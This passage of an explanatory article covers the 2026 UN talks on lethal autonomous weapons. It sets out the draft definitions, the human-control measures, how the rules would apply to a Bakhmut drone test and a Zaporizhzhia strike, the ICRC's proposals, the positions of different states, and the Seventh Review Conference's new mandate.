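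The June draft's definition, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), was close to those that the United States and the ICRC use. The most detailed public account of the final version is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents. In that version, the weapon must also be capable of causing death, and the definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and the timing.

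In den Bosch told the group that one part of the definition depends on the system's effects, according to the United Nations transcript. A drone that searches only for propane tanks can therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon, because the explosion may kill people.

An army that obeyed existing law would already comply with the prohibitions in the drafts. The December draft from the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) prohibited using them to attack civilians or civilian objects. According to the ICRC's summary, the July draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

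Some states thought even this restatement went too far. Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraphs containing the word "must" bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I and didn't want anyone to read the text as proof that the protocol's rules bind it as customary law.

The final report's section on human control is more specific. Under it, states should operate autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of the operation, and be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon where feasible. Other measures address biased training data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

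The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons that are adequately predictable and reliable. Some delegations objected that terms in this part of the draft had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, records in den Bosch explaining a change to one of these paragraphs. The revised text required only that people be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. This is a much weaker safeguard against black boxes, since an army could meet the requirement with a thorough technical manual that the crew never reads.

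The final report also states that responsibility for using an autonomous weapon cannot pass to the machine. In March, the *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, welcomed this principle in an earlier draft but argued that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Courts were already unlikely to accept blaming the machine as an excuse, and the principle does not settle which person, state or company is responsible.

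### Does it work for a drone with no link?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the draft fails for weapons cut off from their operators. He is right about the ability to deactivate a weapon, because the text requires it only where feasible, and an army whose signals are being jammed can say that deactivation wasn't feasible. Türkiye also recorded its view that the text does not require "constant direct human control" and allows a weapon to act by itself within limits a person has already authorised.

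The other control measures apply before launch, so they work reasonably well for a drone without a radio link. Its operators can still limit it to a narrow target class, a small area and a short search. Engineers can also add a way to neutralise the weapon without radio contact, such as a timer that disarms the explosive charge if the drone finds no target.

The CCW has previously regulated weapons that nobody can call back. Its 1996 rules on landmines require that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. The draft's phrase "adequately" reliable is vague by comparison. Its main weakness for drones like these is that the army using them decides how tight the limits must be. An army could call a ten-minute search of one trench a suitable limit,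 or a two-hour search of an entire district.

### Does it give companies any duties?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz's other complaint, that the text gives companies no duties, is correct. The closest thing to a rule for industry was a paragraph in the December draft under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. It would have let states keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. The duty fell on states, but a government could hardly have met it without controlling what its arms makers built and exported.

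In den Bosch deleted that paragraph on 3 September, the day before the group adopted the report. Some delegations found "shall" unacceptable because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons reaching someone other than the intended buyer.

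The deleted paragraph would not have helped much in the Zaporizhzhia case. The component that reached Russia through resellers was a general-purpose computer, not an autonomous weapon, so the rule would not have covered its sale.

Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, also stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data. A court would need that code and data to find out why a drone mistook a bus for a tank.

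Companies would still be affected indirectly, because an army that has to show its drones are reliable will probably ask the manufacturer for test results, and it can require them in the contract.

### What would it have forbidden?

The table applies the main rules to both incidents, including two that the experts left out.

| Rule | Status | Bakhmut test | Zaporizhzhia strike |
|---|---|---|---|
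| Do not attack civilian objects | Existing law, repeated in the December 2025 draft | No known breach | Forbidden if the station was civilian |
| Limit target types, area and duration | In the adopted text | Operators set an area; other limits unknown | Probably met, since planners chose one station |
| Be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible | In the adopted text | Not met, but Ukraine could blame jamming | Apparently not met, but Russia could blame jamming |
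| Attack only objects that are military by nature | In the December 2025 draft, gone by July 2026 | Forbidden if the target classes included civilian types of vehicle | Forbidden even if the army refuelled there |
| Do not target people | ICRC proposal | Forbidden if the drones were searching for people | Not covered, because the software was looking for objects |

The restriction to objects that are military by nature would have made the clearest difference, because a gas station is never a military objective by nature. Russia could not have used its best possible defence, that the station was fuelling army vehicles, and nobody would have had to establish who bought fuel there.

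Russia could still have argued that the attack fell outside the definition, because its planners had chosen one gas station and knew to within minutes when the drone would arrive. The reading proposed by in den Bosch would count against that argument if the same software could also search a wider area.

The Bakhmut test fits the definition more clearly, because the operators launched ten drones into an area without choosing any particular truck or soldier. Yet on the known facts, the adopted text would not have forbidden it. Ukraine would have had to show that it had limited the drones' search and could anticipate their effects, and its reasoning would probably have stayed secret.

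### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest.

Its proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The ban would also cover a weapon whose target profile represents a person in some other way. A drone that searches for army trucks would remain lawful, although it may kill everyone inside them.

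Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons and use them outside war. Human rights law normally allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary, which is hard to judge before anyone knows who the target will be.

Such a ban would be hard to check, because someone could switch a drone from searching for trucks to searching for people on the same day by loading different target classes. Inspectors couldn't tell from the outside which classes were loaded, though investigators might find out from a captured drone if its files were readable, as they reportedly were in Zaporizhzhia.

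The ICRC also wants to restore the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. That would make Ukraine's defence harder but civilian drivers safer. Autonomous drones would have to ignore the civilian cars that Russian troops use in assaults, and Ukraine would need pilots to stop those cars.

The ICRC proposed banning unpredictable weapons themselves. The July draft prohibited using a weapon only in circumstances where nobody can limit its effects, so an army could keep the same weapon for other circumstances. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC told the Review Conference that the idea of a ban had broad support but did not make it into the final text. The ICRC also concluded that the experts had merely confirmed general principles, without agreeing on the content of prohibitions and restrictions.

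Still, in August the ICRC had called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It urged the experts to add the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature before adopting their report, but did not make negotiations conditional on either.

### Who wanted a treaty, and who didn't?

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, over 70 states had taken that position, 66 of them CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

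Austria was among the most insistent. After the experts adopted their report, it complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. But it accepted the report as a basis for negotiation and said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Its remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Austria also feared that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

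Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons can make war less harmful. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, Russia could treat choosing a gas station before launch as sufficient control.

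The United States argued for a non-binding document in a working paper dated 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. The United States said governments could update such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

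Speed is a fair argument for non-binding rules, because a protocol takes years to enter into force and the software in these drones changes between flights. But the American timetable weakened this argument by allowing until the end of 2029 for just a first version. A non-binding document would also give the relatives of someone killed by a drone no new legal claim.

Other opponents of immediate binding rules were less categorical. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that countries with the most advanced technology had to take part. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone but did not say what it should contain.

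Japan has the best argument for a slower process. CCW protocols bind only the states that join them, so a strict protocol without Russia, China and the United States would leave their drones unregulated. But a country can take part for years without agreeing to anything. Stop Killer Robots, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), warned that armies were deploying the technology in the meantime.

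### The Review Conference

On 29 October, shortly before the conference, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign's August count included a few states outside the CCW, so the 98 may not all be among the CCW's 128 members. A Swiss news report excerpted in Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* puts the number at nearly 100. The October resolution, which received 163 votes, called for negotiations without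 requiring a binding result, so the states that voted for it do not necessarily want a treaty.

None of these majorities could decide the matter, because a single objection can block a decision in the CCW. According to the same Swiss report, the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Governments had proposed very different mandates for the expert group, according to 日本時事新聞. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable. They argued that governments should settle their remaining differences while negotiating rather than repeat the same discussion. A proposal in the conference papers gave negotiators an extra year.

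| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-state proposal | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of member states | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

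Talks ran past midnight on 20 November, the last scheduled day. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate".

Descriptions of the outcome differed. The New Indian Express ran AFP's report under a headline about an open path to a pact, while the headline of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised that governments had made no firm commitment. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, Human Rights Watch called it disappointing, and the ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity.

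The conference's final document supports parts of each account. Member states failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they couldn't agree on the opening part of their final declaration. They also never formally reviewed how the treaty and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference. But they endorsed the experts' elements and adopted a new mandate.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary, translated here, the mandate requires the expert group to produce an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of the law of war that apply to autonomous weapons, and ways to implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether governments need to codify and develop the law. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal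 form, including whether member states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The group now has to write the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate required only elements of one. It has 20 days of formal meetings to do so, ten fewer than it spent agreeing on the elements. Its next sessions are on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and it reports to the member states in 2028.

The decision on legal force is still open and has moved to another body that works by consensus, so any member, including the United States or Russia, could block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Even if that body recommended one, the member states would have to agree to adopt it, and each government could then decline to join. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 parties in May 2026.

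Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those bans. Russia told the preparatory meeting that moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive.

### Is accountability part of the mandate?

日本時事新聞 does not list accountability among the subjects in the new mandate. The conference addressed it indirectly by endorsing elements that include the principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine.

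Some governments want to go further. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some participants saw a need for new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, according to a report carried by ThePrint. The experts' final text contains no new rules on the mental element of war crimes, compensation for victims or the liability of manufacturers.

Those governments could use the question of whether to "codify and develop" the law to propose a duty to keep records of what a drone targeted, which would help courts without changing criminal law, or a duty to compensate victims. Any such proposal would need every state in the group to agree, including those whose armies would have to hand over the records or pay.
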